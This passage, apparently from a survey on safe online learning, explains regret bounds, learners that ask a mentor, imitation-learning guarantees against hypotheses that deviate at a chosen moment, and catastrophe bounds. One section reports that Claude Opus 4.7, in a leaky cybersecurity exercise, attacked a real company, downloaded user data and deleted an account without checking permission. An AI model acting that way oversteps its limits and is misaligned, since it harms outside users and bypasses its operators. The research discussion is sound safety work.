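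Since U<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>t</sub>) already assumes an aligned decision in the next round, it equals U<sub>t+1</sub>(y*<sub>t+1</sub>) on average. When we add up the losses from all T decisions, the terms in the middle therefore cancel:

[U<sub>1</sub>(y*<sub>1</sub>) − U<sub>1</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>)] + … + [U<sub>T</sub>(y*<sub>T</sub>) − U<sub>T</sub>(y<sub>T</sub>)] = U<sub>1</sub>(y*<sub>1</sub>) − U<sub>T</sub>(y<sub>T</sub>).

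The right-hand side is the value of acting well throughout minus the value the system achieves, so a regret bound on individual decisions also bounds the total damage. If the system retrains every k rounds, Christiano aims for a bound of order ρk√T, the same adaptation term as in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues.

A trap makes this bound useless by making ρ very large. If choosing the wrong door makes the agent lose one unit in each of T rounds, ρ is about T and the bound is about T√T, which is more than the agent could lose. Rare but expensive errors have the same effect. If one decision could cost $1 billion instead of $100, the bound for a million decisions rises from about $100,000 to $1 trillion.

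Christiano's condition is demanding because it requires that all the AI systems in the world together be unable to corrupt their training quickly or to seize resources from people. He proposes solving this low-stakes case first because it isolates one part of the problem, finding a good training objective. He doesn't claim that it describes the real world.

Even where the condition is met, harm can build up slowly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the AI systems were doing, the situation could still deteriorate. Retraining would not correct this, because the people giving feedback would see nothing wrong with any individual step.

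### A real error during a simulated attack

Testing inside a simulation is one way to lower the stakes, as long as the simulation is sealed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a case from that year in which the simulation wasn't sealed. In a cybersecurity exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

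After failing to find the name, the model came across a real company with an almost identical name. It recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. It attacked the company's system, downloaded users' data and deleted a user account.

Such errors were rare. In Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an initial review found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six were separate runs of this exercise, and in each of them a Claude model attacked the same company.

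Anthropic could recover from the error because the model made no attempt to hide its actions, the records survived, and the company has since added tests for this kind of behavior. The users could recover only partly. A backup might restore the deleted account, but nobody can undo the exposure of private data. This permanent harm was still far smaller than the catastrophes that concern Christiano.

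No guarantee limited the harm. The real company's application had a few hundred users, and the same mistake could have done much more harm if the similar name had belonged to a hospital. Feedback was also slow. The earliest incident in the initial review dated from April, but Anthropic didn't discover the incidents until late July, after the model had made the same mistake in four runs without being corrected in between. The first two affected organizations it reached had not noticed anything.

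Weighting errors by their stakes would not have helped, because the people running the test believed that nothing real was at stake. Once the model realized that the company was real, it knew more than they did, but it almost never questioned whether it had permission to attack. When Anthropic replayed part of the episode and added a note from the operator saying that access was prohibited, the model left the company alone every time. If the model had asked the operator first, that would probably have prevented the harm.

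## Learners that ask when their hypotheses disagree

The halving algorithm always answers, even when 513 of its rules would flag an order and 511 would let it pass. Instead of guessing in such cases, a learner could ask a mentor, a trusted human or system that supplies the answer. Questions take up the mentor's time, so the value of asking depends on how many questions it takes to prevent a mistake.

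### Be right or say "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define KWIK, a framework in which the learner may not guess. In each round, an adversary picks an input, and the learner either predicts the output or answers "I don't know". The learner observes the true output, or a noisy version of it, only after answering "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction in a run must be within ε of the true value. The number of "I don't know" answers must stay within a limit B(ε, δ), however long the run.

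With finitely many rules and no noise, a method called enumeration meets this standard. It keeps the same list of rules as the halving algorithm. When all the listed rules agree on an order, it gives their answer; otherwise it asks for the right answer and deletes every rule that was wrong. The right rule is never deleted, so a unanimous answer is always right. Each question removes at least one other rule, so a learner that starts with N rules asks at most N − 1 questions. With its 1,024 rules, the hypothetical prescription checker would make no mistakes but might ask 1,023 questions, while the halving algorithm would ask none and make at most ten mistakes.

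The checker can need that many questions. The sequence of orders that causes 1,023 mistakes for a learner that follows one rule at a time also forces the checker to ask 1,023 questions, because only one rule disagrees with the rest on each new order, and the verdict eliminates only that rule. The same problem arises under more ordinary conditions when the rules are dose limits and a doctor raises a dose one unit at a time. Each new dose is dangerous under only one of the remaining limits, so the checker has to ask at every step.

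In return, the pharmacist has less to review. The halving algorithm could make a mistake on any order, so someone has to review them all. Enumeration needs verdicts only on the orders it asks about, so the hospital could leave the others unreviewed from the first day.

This saving depends entirely on realizability. If the danger lies in a pair of drugs, which no rule in the class can capture, the checker can again be left with a single wrong rule. No other rule is left to disagree with it, so the checker never asks. Li and colleagues want the limit on questions to hold even when the right rule is outside the class, so a KWIK learner has to stop asking eventually, whether or not it has found the right rule.

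A learner needs more observations when outcomes are noisy. To estimate a drug's success rate to within ε = 0.05 with probability 1 − δ = 0.95, the learner answers "I don't know" for the first (1/(2ε²)) ln(2/δ) patients, or about 738.

### Trading questions for mistakes

A learner needs far fewer questions if it may make even one mistake. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) describes a learner that, given 1,024 rules, answers with the majority if fewer than √1,024 = 32 rules are in the minority, and otherwise asks. Each question eliminates at least 32 rules, so the learner can ask at most 32 before its first mistake. That mistake leaves fewer than 32 rules, and enumeration then needs at most 30 more questions.

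The general limit for k mistakes and N rules is (k + 1)N<sup>1/(k+1)</sup> questions. For the checker, this gives:

| Mistakes allowed | Most questions needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 (by enumeration) |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 3 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 (by halving) |

Allowing the first mistake reduces the number of questions by about 960, the second by 34 and the fourth by only two. A learner that adjusts its threshold after every order needs slightly fewer questions, about 45 if it may make one mistake. Sayedi and colleagues point out that this is the same problem as the well-known puzzle of using two eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking.

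The learner in this model receives the true answer after every prediction, so a hospital that allows even one mistake may have to go back to reviewing every order.

For rules that react to single signs, like the checker's, Sayedi and colleagues give a method that takes much less computation. The checker sorts the ten signs into dangerous, harmless and undecided, and all of them start as undecided. It flags any order with a sign known to be dangerous and passes any order whose signs are all known to be harmless. If an order has exactly one undecided sign and no dangerous one, the checker asks, and the verdict shows whether that sign is dangerous. If an order has two or more undecided signs, the checker flags it, and a false alarm shows that all of those signs are harmless.

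Each false alarm settles at least two signs and each question settles one, so a checker that raises M false alarms asks at most 10 − 2M questions. The checker never lets a dangerous order pass, so the pharmacist only has to review the orders it flags or asks about. A hospital that mainly worries about missing dangerous orders can therefore catch them all with at most ten questions and false alarms combined. Avoiding false alarms as well can take 1,023 questions.

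### Imitating a mentor

These methods delete any rule that is ever wrong, so they need a mentor who follows a fixed rule. But a doctor may treat similar patients differently, and each treatment affects what happens next. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning* (Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison) combines KWIK and mistake-bound learning for a system that learns partly from a teacher's demonstrations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) goes further and allows both the mentor and the environment to be random and to change over time. The environment also never restarts, whereas earlier theory about imitation assumed that it does.

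The learner tries to act as the mentor would. It has a list of models of the mentor, each of which gives a probability for every action in every situation. In each round it takes four steps.

1. It multiplies each model's prior weight by the probabilities that the model gave to the mentor's past choices, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learner's own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if the model's weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
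3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the mentor to choose.

Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the choice is between drugs A and B. The first model gives A a probability of 0.7, the second 0.5 and the third 0. If α is 0.2, the learner drops the third model, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The lowest probabilities are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the learner asks with the remaining probability, 0.2. If α is 0.05, it keeps all three models. The lowest probabilities are 0 for A and 0.3 for B, so it asks with probability 0.7.

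If the third model is true, the mentor would never take A. The learner with the higher α takes it on its own half the time, while the one with the lower α never does. As long as the true model is among those the learner keeps, its own probability of taking any action never exceeds the mentor's.

### Three theorems

Let w be the true model's prior weight, |A| the number of possible actions, and θ<sub>t</sub> the probability that the learner asks in round t. Theorem 1 concerns the questions:

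E[Σ<sub>t</sub> θ<sub>t</sub>³] ≤ |A| α<sup>−3</sup> (24/w + 12).

The expected sum of the cubed probabilities is finite, so the learner asks less and less often, but this doesn't limit the total number of questions. If the probability θ<sub>t</sub> were 1/√t, for example, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the learner would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million rounds and would never stop completely.

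Theorem 2 concerns the true model:

P(the learner keeps the true model in every round) ≥ 1 − α/w.

If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, the probability is at least 99.9%. It is this high because the true model's weight rarely falls far. The inverse of that weight starts at 1/w, and its expected value never rises. The learner can drop the true model only if the inverse exceeds 1/α, and the chance that this ever happens is at most (1/w)/(1/α) = α/w.

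Theorem 5 concerns bad events. In words, if something would be extremely unlikely during the first t rounds with the mentor in charge, it is also unlikely with the learner in charge. Let p be the event's probability under the mentor, let s be the right-hand side of Theorem 1, and let z = t²s/(27p). Then

P(the event happens and the learner always keeps the true model) ≤ t²s / (ln z − 3 ln ln(1 + z<sup>1/3</sup>))³.

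The theorem applies only if an action has the same effects whoever chose it. Unlike guarantees that add up losses, it puts no limit on how bad the event may be.

The learner can make an event somewhat more likely than the mentor would. Suppose the mentor chooses A with probability 0.2, and the only other model the learner keeps gives A probability 0.7. The learner chooses A on its own with probability 0.2 and asks the mentor with probability 0.5. The mentor then chooses A in a fifth of those cases, which brings the total probability of A to 0.3. Such increases can multiply over many rounds, so the limit in Theorem 5 falls only slowly as p gets smaller.

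### A travel agency with half a million models

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the agent says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which makes 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 possible models of the agent. The agent can choose any of 16 combinations of features or do nothing, for a total of 17 actions. A client leaves once the recommendations fit some other set of probabilities more than 100 times better than the right one.

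With α = 10<sup>−14</sup>, the learner asked an average of 487 questions per run over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, and no client left. A client wants a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, and the learner asked a question in roughly 4% of those. It was also very cautious. After 1,000 steps in one run, the kept models gave one combination of features probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44. The model with the most weight gave it 0.22, but the learner used the lowest value, 0.11.

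Theorem 1 does not explain this success. If all the models start with equal weight, its limit is

17 × 10<sup>42</sup> × (24 × 531,441 + 12) ≈ 2 × 10<sup>50</sup>.

Even a learner that asked in every step would have a sum of only 32,768, so the limit rules out nothing. If α were raised to 10<sup>−8</sup>, the limit would still be about 2 × 10<sup>32</sup>. Theorem 5 is almost as uninformative here, because for its limit to fall below 1, the event's probability under the mentor would need to start with more than 10<sup>19</sup> zeros after the decimal point.

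Theorem 2, however, limits the chance that the learner ever drops the true model to 531,441 × 10<sup>−14</sup>, or about five in a billion. While the learner keeps the true model, it never does anything that the agent would never do. If a client always requires a Michelin star, the same limit therefore applies to the chance that the learner ever recommends a restaurant without one. The proofs give excellent protection against actions the mentor would never take, but the evidence about actions the mentor rarely takes, and about the number of questions, comes from the simulation.

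### How low α has to be

Cohen presented the result on an AI safety research forum in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), as a way to limit the damage from hypotheses that err at a chosen moment. In the discussion, Koen Holtman constructed a case in which the method fails. His case has 10 billion equally weighted models. All but one imitate the mentor perfectly until the mentor is distracted, and then choose the same action, which kills the mentor.

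If α is 10<sup>−4</sup>, the learner keeps only 10,000 of these models, and the chance that the true one is among them is one in a million. The kept models all agree on the fatal action, so the learner takes it without asking. Afterwards the models disagree and the learner asks, but the mentor is dead and can't supply an action. Holtman observed that the learner would then gradually learn to do nothing. If α is 10<sup>−11</sup>, the learner keeps all the models, including the true one, and asks at the critical moment.

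Cohen replied that a low enough α makes the chance of ever dropping the true model as small as one wants, and that the learner can ask questions rarely but still at the right time. Holtman accepted this when α is below one divided by the number of models. Theorem 2 also gives no guarantee when α is above w.

However, nobody knows w. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w, but say they can't offer general guidance on how to estimate w. A very low α is safer, but dividing α by ten multiplies the limit in Theorem 1 by a thousand.

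### How the number of questions grows

If α is a fixed fraction of w, the limit in Theorem 1 grows roughly as the fourth power of 1/w. Each extra bit in the true model's description then multiplies the limit by 16, but adds at most one mistake to the bound for a predictor that uses the full mixture. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better proof could remove it.

Some of the growth is unavoidable, as Paul Christiano showed in the same discussion. Suppose there are N equally likely hypotheses, only one of which is right, and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action, and the right one disagrees. On each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis disagrees with all the rest. Exactly one hypothesis disagrees on every decision, so the learner can't tell which decision is dangerous and has to ask about all N. The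 number of questions therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/w.

Cohen found this case far-fetched. At first, many wrong models will make the same bad predictions, so each question will eliminate a large share of them and the true model's weight will rise quickly. A designer can speed this up by letting the mentor make all the choices for an initial period. The surviving models will predict the mentor well and err only at selected moments. From then on, the important quantity is their weight relative to the true model's.

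Vanessa Kosoy sketched a method whose cost depends on this ratio. Suppose the mentor is deterministic and there are two possible actions. The true model has a weight of at least δ, and the harmful models have a total weight of at most ε. The learner acts only if the models for one action outweigh those for the other by more than ε, or if no models support the other action. The harmful models can then never tip the balance. Leaving constants aside, the number of questions is about

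log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

If δ is one in a million and ε is one in 10,000, this is a little over 100, compared with about a million in Christiano's case. Christiano agreed that this settled the matter for deterministic mentors and expected the ratio to be squared for random ones. But he thought the ratio might well be 2<sup>100</sup> or more, which would make the method useless. Running so many models at once would also be a problem.

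Cohen expected a much smaller ratio, because a harmful model has to compute both what the mentor would do and when to deviate, which should make it longer than the true model. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole. A short program might derive a compressed description of a person, while the true model has to contain that description in full. If models take a trillion bits to describe, he wouldn't be surprised if the harmful ones were 100 bits shorter.

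Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when harmful models would err. Cohen thought many would err at the same especially important moments, so one question could expose them all. Christiano objected that a competent model would avoid erring at a moment when others were likely to trigger a question.

Neither side had a theorem or an experiment to settle the size of the ratio. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) later examined six arguments that advanced imitation learners could cause human extinction, including one of Christiano's, and concluded that the arguments are flawed.

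### When every model is wrong in the same way

All these results require the true mentor to be on the list. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic, since a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. They think a good approximation would plausibly be enough, but leave this for future research.

In practice, a developer might train several neural networks and have the system ask whenever the networks disagree. Vlad Mikulik, another participant in the *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* discussion, doubted that such a group would contain anything like the true mentor, and worried that its members would share errors. Cohen agreed that they might, and claimed to have solved the problem only in theory, for ideal Bayesian reasoning.

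Recent tests of language models support Mikulik's worry. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families answered the same questions. When all four agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 70.2% on the broader MMLU-Pro test. A system that asked for help only when these models disagreed would therefore answer wrongly on 23% of the GPQA questions where they agreed.

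Challenging a unanimous answer helps a little. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tests groups of medical language models by showing them retrieved evidence against their answer. Wrong unanimous answers changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. A change is therefore a useful warning sign, but most shared errors did not change.

A different approach assumes only that some of the models are safe, not that any of them is exactly right. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) starts with a simple algorithm that gives each output its median probability across the models, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If most of the models are safe, the chance of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' own chances divided by their overlap. With three safe models out of five, a 0.1% chance for each and an overlap of 0.5, the limit is 0.6%. The full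 algorithm abstains when it finds too little agreement, and nobody has to know which models are safe. But the limit gives little protection against an error that all the safe models are likely to make.

### An agent that assumes the worst

Adam Shimi objected to Cohen's result on more practical grounds, arguing that an imitator can't do much better than its mentor. If other methods produce more capable systems, developers will have a strong incentive to use them instead.

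An earlier design avoids this limitation by learning from rewards as well. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to models of the world. In each round, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and it follows the plan for which this value is highest.

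Suppose a model with 97% of the weight predicts a reward of 0.9 for a new treatment, and a model with the other 3% predicts a disaster, with a reward of 0. Both predict 0.6 for the usual treatment. If β is 0.95, the agent considers only the first model and chooses the new treatment, but if β is 0.99, it considers both models and chooses the usual one.

Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it also needs a mentor. In each round, it draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. If the mentor would beat the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the agent asks the mentor to choose the action. It also asks whenever its own worst case is zero.

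Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that the probability of asking approaches zero. They also prove the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. For any event in a broad class chosen in advance, the designer can set β high enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never causes the event unless the mentor has already caused it. The designer doesn't have to be able to describe the event, which makes the theorem useful for failures nobody has thought of.

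The theorem has limitations similar to those of the imitation result. The true environment and the true mentor must both be among the agent's models, and the general version of the agent is intractable to compute. A high β also makes the agent less likely to do harmless new things, such as giving a better treatment that the mentor has never tried. The guarantee covers a kind of event only until the mentor causes it. If a doctor acting as mentor gives one patient a dangerous combination of drugs, the guarantee no longer covers the agent giving it to others.

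## Bounding the chance of catastrophe

Cohen and Hutter's guarantee covers only the kinds of event that the mentor has never caused. A doctor who treats enough patients will eventually cause many kinds of harm, because every decision carries some risk. In such settings, a guarantee has to bound the chance of catastrophe over the system's whole life.

Small risks add up. If a system has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in each round, its chance of getting through a million rounds without one is

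(1 − 0.000001)<sup>1,000,000</sup> ≈ e<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 37%.

To raise this to 99%, the risk per round would have to be about one in 100 million.

A falling risk helps only if it falls fast enough. Suppose the risk in round t is 1/(t + 1). Over a million rounds the average risk is only about 0.0013%, and it keeps falling, but the chance of surviving all million rounds is about one in a million. If the risk in round t is 1/(t + 1)² instead, the chance of survival stays above 50% forever. In general, if the risks sum to s, the chance of survival is at least 1 − s and at most e<sup>−s</sup>. An ordinary regret bound only makes the average loss per round approach zero, so it is too weak to bound the chance of catastrophe.

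### Bandits with catastrophes

An early model appears in *Online Learning 2*, a 2016 forum post based on an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor. The learner must choose one policy from a finite set. It starts with an exploration phase in which catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because people only evaluate the proposed actions. It then commits to one policy for real use. A policy's payoff is its reward minus a penalty equal to its risk of catastrophe divided by the risk tolerance, a very small number.

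Random tests find rare dangers too slowly. To be 95% confident that a policy fails on fewer than one in a billion inputs, a developer would have to test about three billion random inputs without seeing a failure. The post proposes drawing test inputs from a guess about where each policy is likely to fail. The guess must contain a grain of truth, meaning it gives every dangerous input at least a known fraction of the probability that a perfect guess would. If 1% of the inputs drawn this way make the policy fail, 300 tests have a 95% chance of revealing the flaw. The learner also caps the penalty for catastrophes in its calculations, so the number of tests depends on the quality of the guess, not on the risk tolerance.

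A similar method works when an adversary chooses the inputs and the learner decides in each round whether to act or only explore. Over T rounds, the learner's regret and its number of exploration rounds both grow roughly like T<sup>5/6</sup>, which is 100,000 when T is one million.

According to the post, a guess with a grain of truth for every policy and every input may be very hard to find, and the method fails if the AI can escape from the simulation. Anthropic's cybersecurity exercise shows that a configuration error can have the same effect.

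### An advisor who never enters a trap

In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), the learner acts in the real environment from the first round, with no harmless exploration phase. It gets only one attempt, but it can delegate any decision to an advisor. Kosoy observes that the usual low-regret algorithms for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

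The advisor must never take an action that reduces the best long-run result still achievable, so it never enters a trap. In every state, it must also have at least a small probability ε of taking an action that is best in the long run.

1. It starts with N equally weighted hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor.
2. At regular intervals, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current weights and plans as if that hypothesis were true.
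3. Before each planned action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions. Otherwise, the learner delegates.
4. It updates the weights after each observation and discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold.

If the learner plans about H rounds ahead, its regret is of order H<sup>3/4</sup> and it delegates about H<sup>1/4</sup> times, ignoring other factors. For H = 100 million, this gives a regret of a million, or 1% of the maximum, and 100 delegations. The advisor may choose the best action only rarely, so the learner can perform far better than its advisor, which avoids Shimi's objection to imitation.

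The other factors are large, however. The regret bound includes a factor of N<sup>3/2</sup>, which is 32,768 for 1,024 hypotheses. This factor alone makes the bound uninformative until H exceeds about 10<sup>18</sup> rounds. The proof also requires a finite number of states.

The conditions on the advisor are stricter than they look. *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, a follow-up, considers an environment in which a catastrophe might happen at any time unless someone prevents it. Suppose a hospital's backup generator has a fault that could cause a fatal power cut on any day. Each day of delay risks permanent loss, so an advisor who never loses long-run value would have to start the best possible repair immediately, which requires already knowing the solution to the hardest part of the problem.

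### The chance of surviving every round

Plaut and colleagues make survival itself the objective. Let μ<sub>t</sub>(x, y) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round t if the learner takes action y on input x, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T rounds is the product

μ<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>1</sub>) × μ<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>, y<sub>2</sub>) × … × μ<sub>T</sub>(x<sub>T</sub>, y<sub>T</sub>).

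The learner never observes these chances, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It can ask a mentor, who follows a fixed policy π and shows the learner which action to take. Regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus the learner's. The aim is for both the total regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

To act without asking, the learner has to transfer what the mentor did in one case to similar cases. Plaut and colleagues call the assumption that makes this possible local generalization:

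|μ<sub>t</sub>(x, π(x)) − μ<sub>t</sub>(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

If L is 1 and two patients differ by 0.001, giving one of them the treatment that the mentor chose for the other adds at most 0.1% to the risk.

Similarity alone isn't enough. Suppose there are two drugs, and each patient has a single measurement, spread evenly between 0 and 1. The scale has 2,000 equal sections. In each section, one drug is safe, while the other carries a risk that rises from zero at the edges to 0.025% in the middle. Which drug is safe varies from section to section without any pattern.

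A learner that asks 1,000 questions about a million patients leaves at least 1,000 sections unexplored. About 500,000 patients fall into these sections, where the learner can only guess, so about 250,000 get the wrong drug. Each wrong drug carries an average 0.0125% risk of catastrophe. These risks add up to about 31, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is below one in a trillion, while the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

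Theorem 4.1 generalizes this example. For any learner whose questions become rare, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows, even if the mentor is perfectly safe and the learner knows all the inputs in advance. The proof uses more sections than questions but fewer than rounds. With too many sections, the wrong drug would never be dangerous enough, because similar patients must have similar risks.

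### A mistake bound inside the proof

The positive result therefore assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the standard online model. Either the class has finite Littlestone dimension, or it has finite VC dimension and the adversary is smoothed. The algorithm combines Hedge with a test for unfamiliar inputs.

1. With a small probability, the learner asks the mentor, whatever the input, and uses the answer to update the weights of the candidate policies.
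2. Otherwise, it draws a policy at random according to the weights and looks at the action this policy proposes.
3. It finds the most similar earlier input on which the mentor took the same action. If that input is within a distance r, the learner takes the action. If not, it asks.

The test in step 3 limits the harm from any one error to L × r, because the mentor took the same action in a similar case. The proof then adds up the harm:

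added chance of catastrophe ≤ (number of mistakes) × L × r.

A mistake here is a round in which the proposed action differs from the mentor's. The theory of finite mistakes thus provides one factor, and the similarity test provides the other. The test also limits the harm from each error, which a mistake bound alone does not do. It therefore no longer matters whether errors cluster in the most dangerous rounds.

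With n features per input, the bound on the added chance of catastrophe falls in proportion to T<sup>−1/(2n+1)</sup>, apart from a logarithmic factor. A longer lifetime T gives a lower bound, even though risks can only accumulate, because the designer fixes T in advance and makes the learner stricter about similarity when T is larger. The bound improves very slowly when there are many features. With ten features, T has to reach 10<sup>42</sup> before T<sup>−1/21</sup> falls to 1%.

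A separate algorithm gives explicit numbers for dose limits, which have an infinite Littlestone dimension. The learner divides the scale from 0 to 1 into g intervals, asks about the first dose in each, and copies the answer for later doses there. After T/g doses have fallen in an interval, the learner splits it in half and asks again in any half that has no answer yet. With L = 1, it asks at most 5g questions, and the added chance of catastrophe is at most 4T/g². For a million doses and g = 20,000, the learner asks at most 100,000 questions and the added risk is at most 1%. For 100 million doses, at most a million questions give the same 1% bound.

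An adversary can still force many mistakes by sending doses close to the limit, but a dose barely above the limit does only slightly more harm than one barely below it.

This protection disappears if danger begins abruptly. Plaut and colleagues prove that without local generalization, a learner that rarely asks for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when inputs are independent and the mentor's policy is a single interval. Suppose one of 30,000 equal sections of the scale requires a different drug, and any mistake is fatal. A learner that asks 1,000 questions has at most about a 3% chance of finding that section. If it treats a million patients, at least one will almost certainly fall in that section.

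### Earning reward where actions can't be undone

Systems usually have to do more than avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward, in environments that may contain traps and never reset. Regret is the gap between the agent's total reward and what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so it includes all the reward the agent loses by falling into a trap.

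The proof transforms a standard learner in three steps. Suppose an agent acts for a million rounds, its policy class has Littlestone dimension 10, there are two actions, and L is 1.

First, the agent asks the mentor in a random 10% of rounds. This raises the limit on mistakes from ten to an average of 10/0.1 = 100, as it would for a pharmacist who reviews a random sample of orders.

The agent also asks whenever no similar case lies within a distance of 0.0001. Each mistake then adds at most 0.01% to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of at most 1%. With one feature ranging from 0 to 1, this takes up to about 20,000 further questions. With two features, the same spacing could take about 200 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

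The last step turns the guarantee about avoiding catastrophe into one about reward, without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes its chances of avoiding catastrophe, so its guarantee holds for any assignment of these chances that satisfies local generalization. The proof can therefore use chances that measure how far the agent's future states drift from the mentor's. The resulting bound on regret is the number of mistakes plus T times the added chance of catastrophe. In the example, this is 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 units of reward out of a possible million.

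In general, regret and the number of questions both grow like T<sup>(2n+1)/(2n+2)</sup>. With ten features and a million rounds, this is about 530,000, ignoring other factors. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that an initial set of recorded mentor decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The paper's lung scan example shows how much depends on measuring similarity well. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry similar cancer risks, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to treat the two scans as very different. The agent doesn't need to know the right measure or the value of L, but it must recognize unfamiliar states perfectly. No existing detector can do this reliably.

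### Acting without a mentor

As the number of deployed systems grows, it may become impractical to give each one a human supervisor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers a system that can only abstain, for a reward of 0, or carry out an existing policy. The policy's reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. It is positive for the most familiar input and changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input. Inputs are independent draws from one distribution, and when the system abstains, it does not learn what reward the policy would have earned.

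Most bandit algorithms start by trying every option once, but Liaw and Plaut prove that a learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret if the average distance of the inputs is infinite. Caution doesn't always keep regret low either. If every input lies at distance T, acting might earn 1 each time or lose about LT at the first attempt, and the learner can't find out which without acting. No algorithm can then guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

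The algorithm abstains whenever an input is further away than about ln T, where T is the number of rounds (ln T is 13.8 for a million rounds). It divides the region within that distance into small cells and acts in each cell until the results show that acting there does harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret per round approaches zero, though slowly if inputs have many features or are often far away.

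This result bounds total loss but doesn't bound the chance of catastrophe. With L = 1 and a million rounds, a single error can cause a loss of about 14. The trusted region is larger for a longer life, so the algorithm allows larger single errors, whereas the mentor-based algorithms become stricter. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable for every T, because enough later rounds can make up for any fixed loss. The model therefore doesn't capture irreparable harms such as a patient's death.

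### A known safe fallback

A policy already known to be safe can take the mentor's place. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm for robots and similar systems. It starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Each episode has a safety budget, which limits the expected total cost of events such as collisions.

Before each action, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and following the cautious policy afterwards. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy takes over. For example, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, an action with an estimate of 2 is allowed, but one with an estimate of 4 triggers the cautious policy. (The actual calculation gives later costs less weight.) Data from each episode improve the model, so the estimates become less pessimistic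 and the cautious policy takes over less often.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove a regret bound that, for suitable environments, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Both proofs assume that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In practice, SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much the predictions of several neural networks differ.

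In five simulated tasks with different physics from the cautious policy's training, SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout. It performed at least as well as any of the three other algorithms that also did so. Wendl and colleagues then trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires. In five repetitions, it stayed within the budget and ended up with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

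This is the strongest practical evidence for any of these methods, but it concerns average costs, and the system resets after each episode. If the cost is the chance of a fatal crash and the budget is 1% per episode, the chance of getting through 1,000 episodes without one can be as low as 0.99<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 0.004%. To keep the total chance of a crash over those episodes below 1%, the budget would have to be 0.001% per episode. An experiment of this size could not check whether a system meets that budget.

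### What each guarantee needs

All these methods need some way to learn about danger without experiencing it.

| Work | Source of information about danger | Main assumptions | What the theorem limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Online Learning 2* | Harmless exploration phase | A guess with a grain of truth; some policy carries no risk | Shortfall of the final policy |
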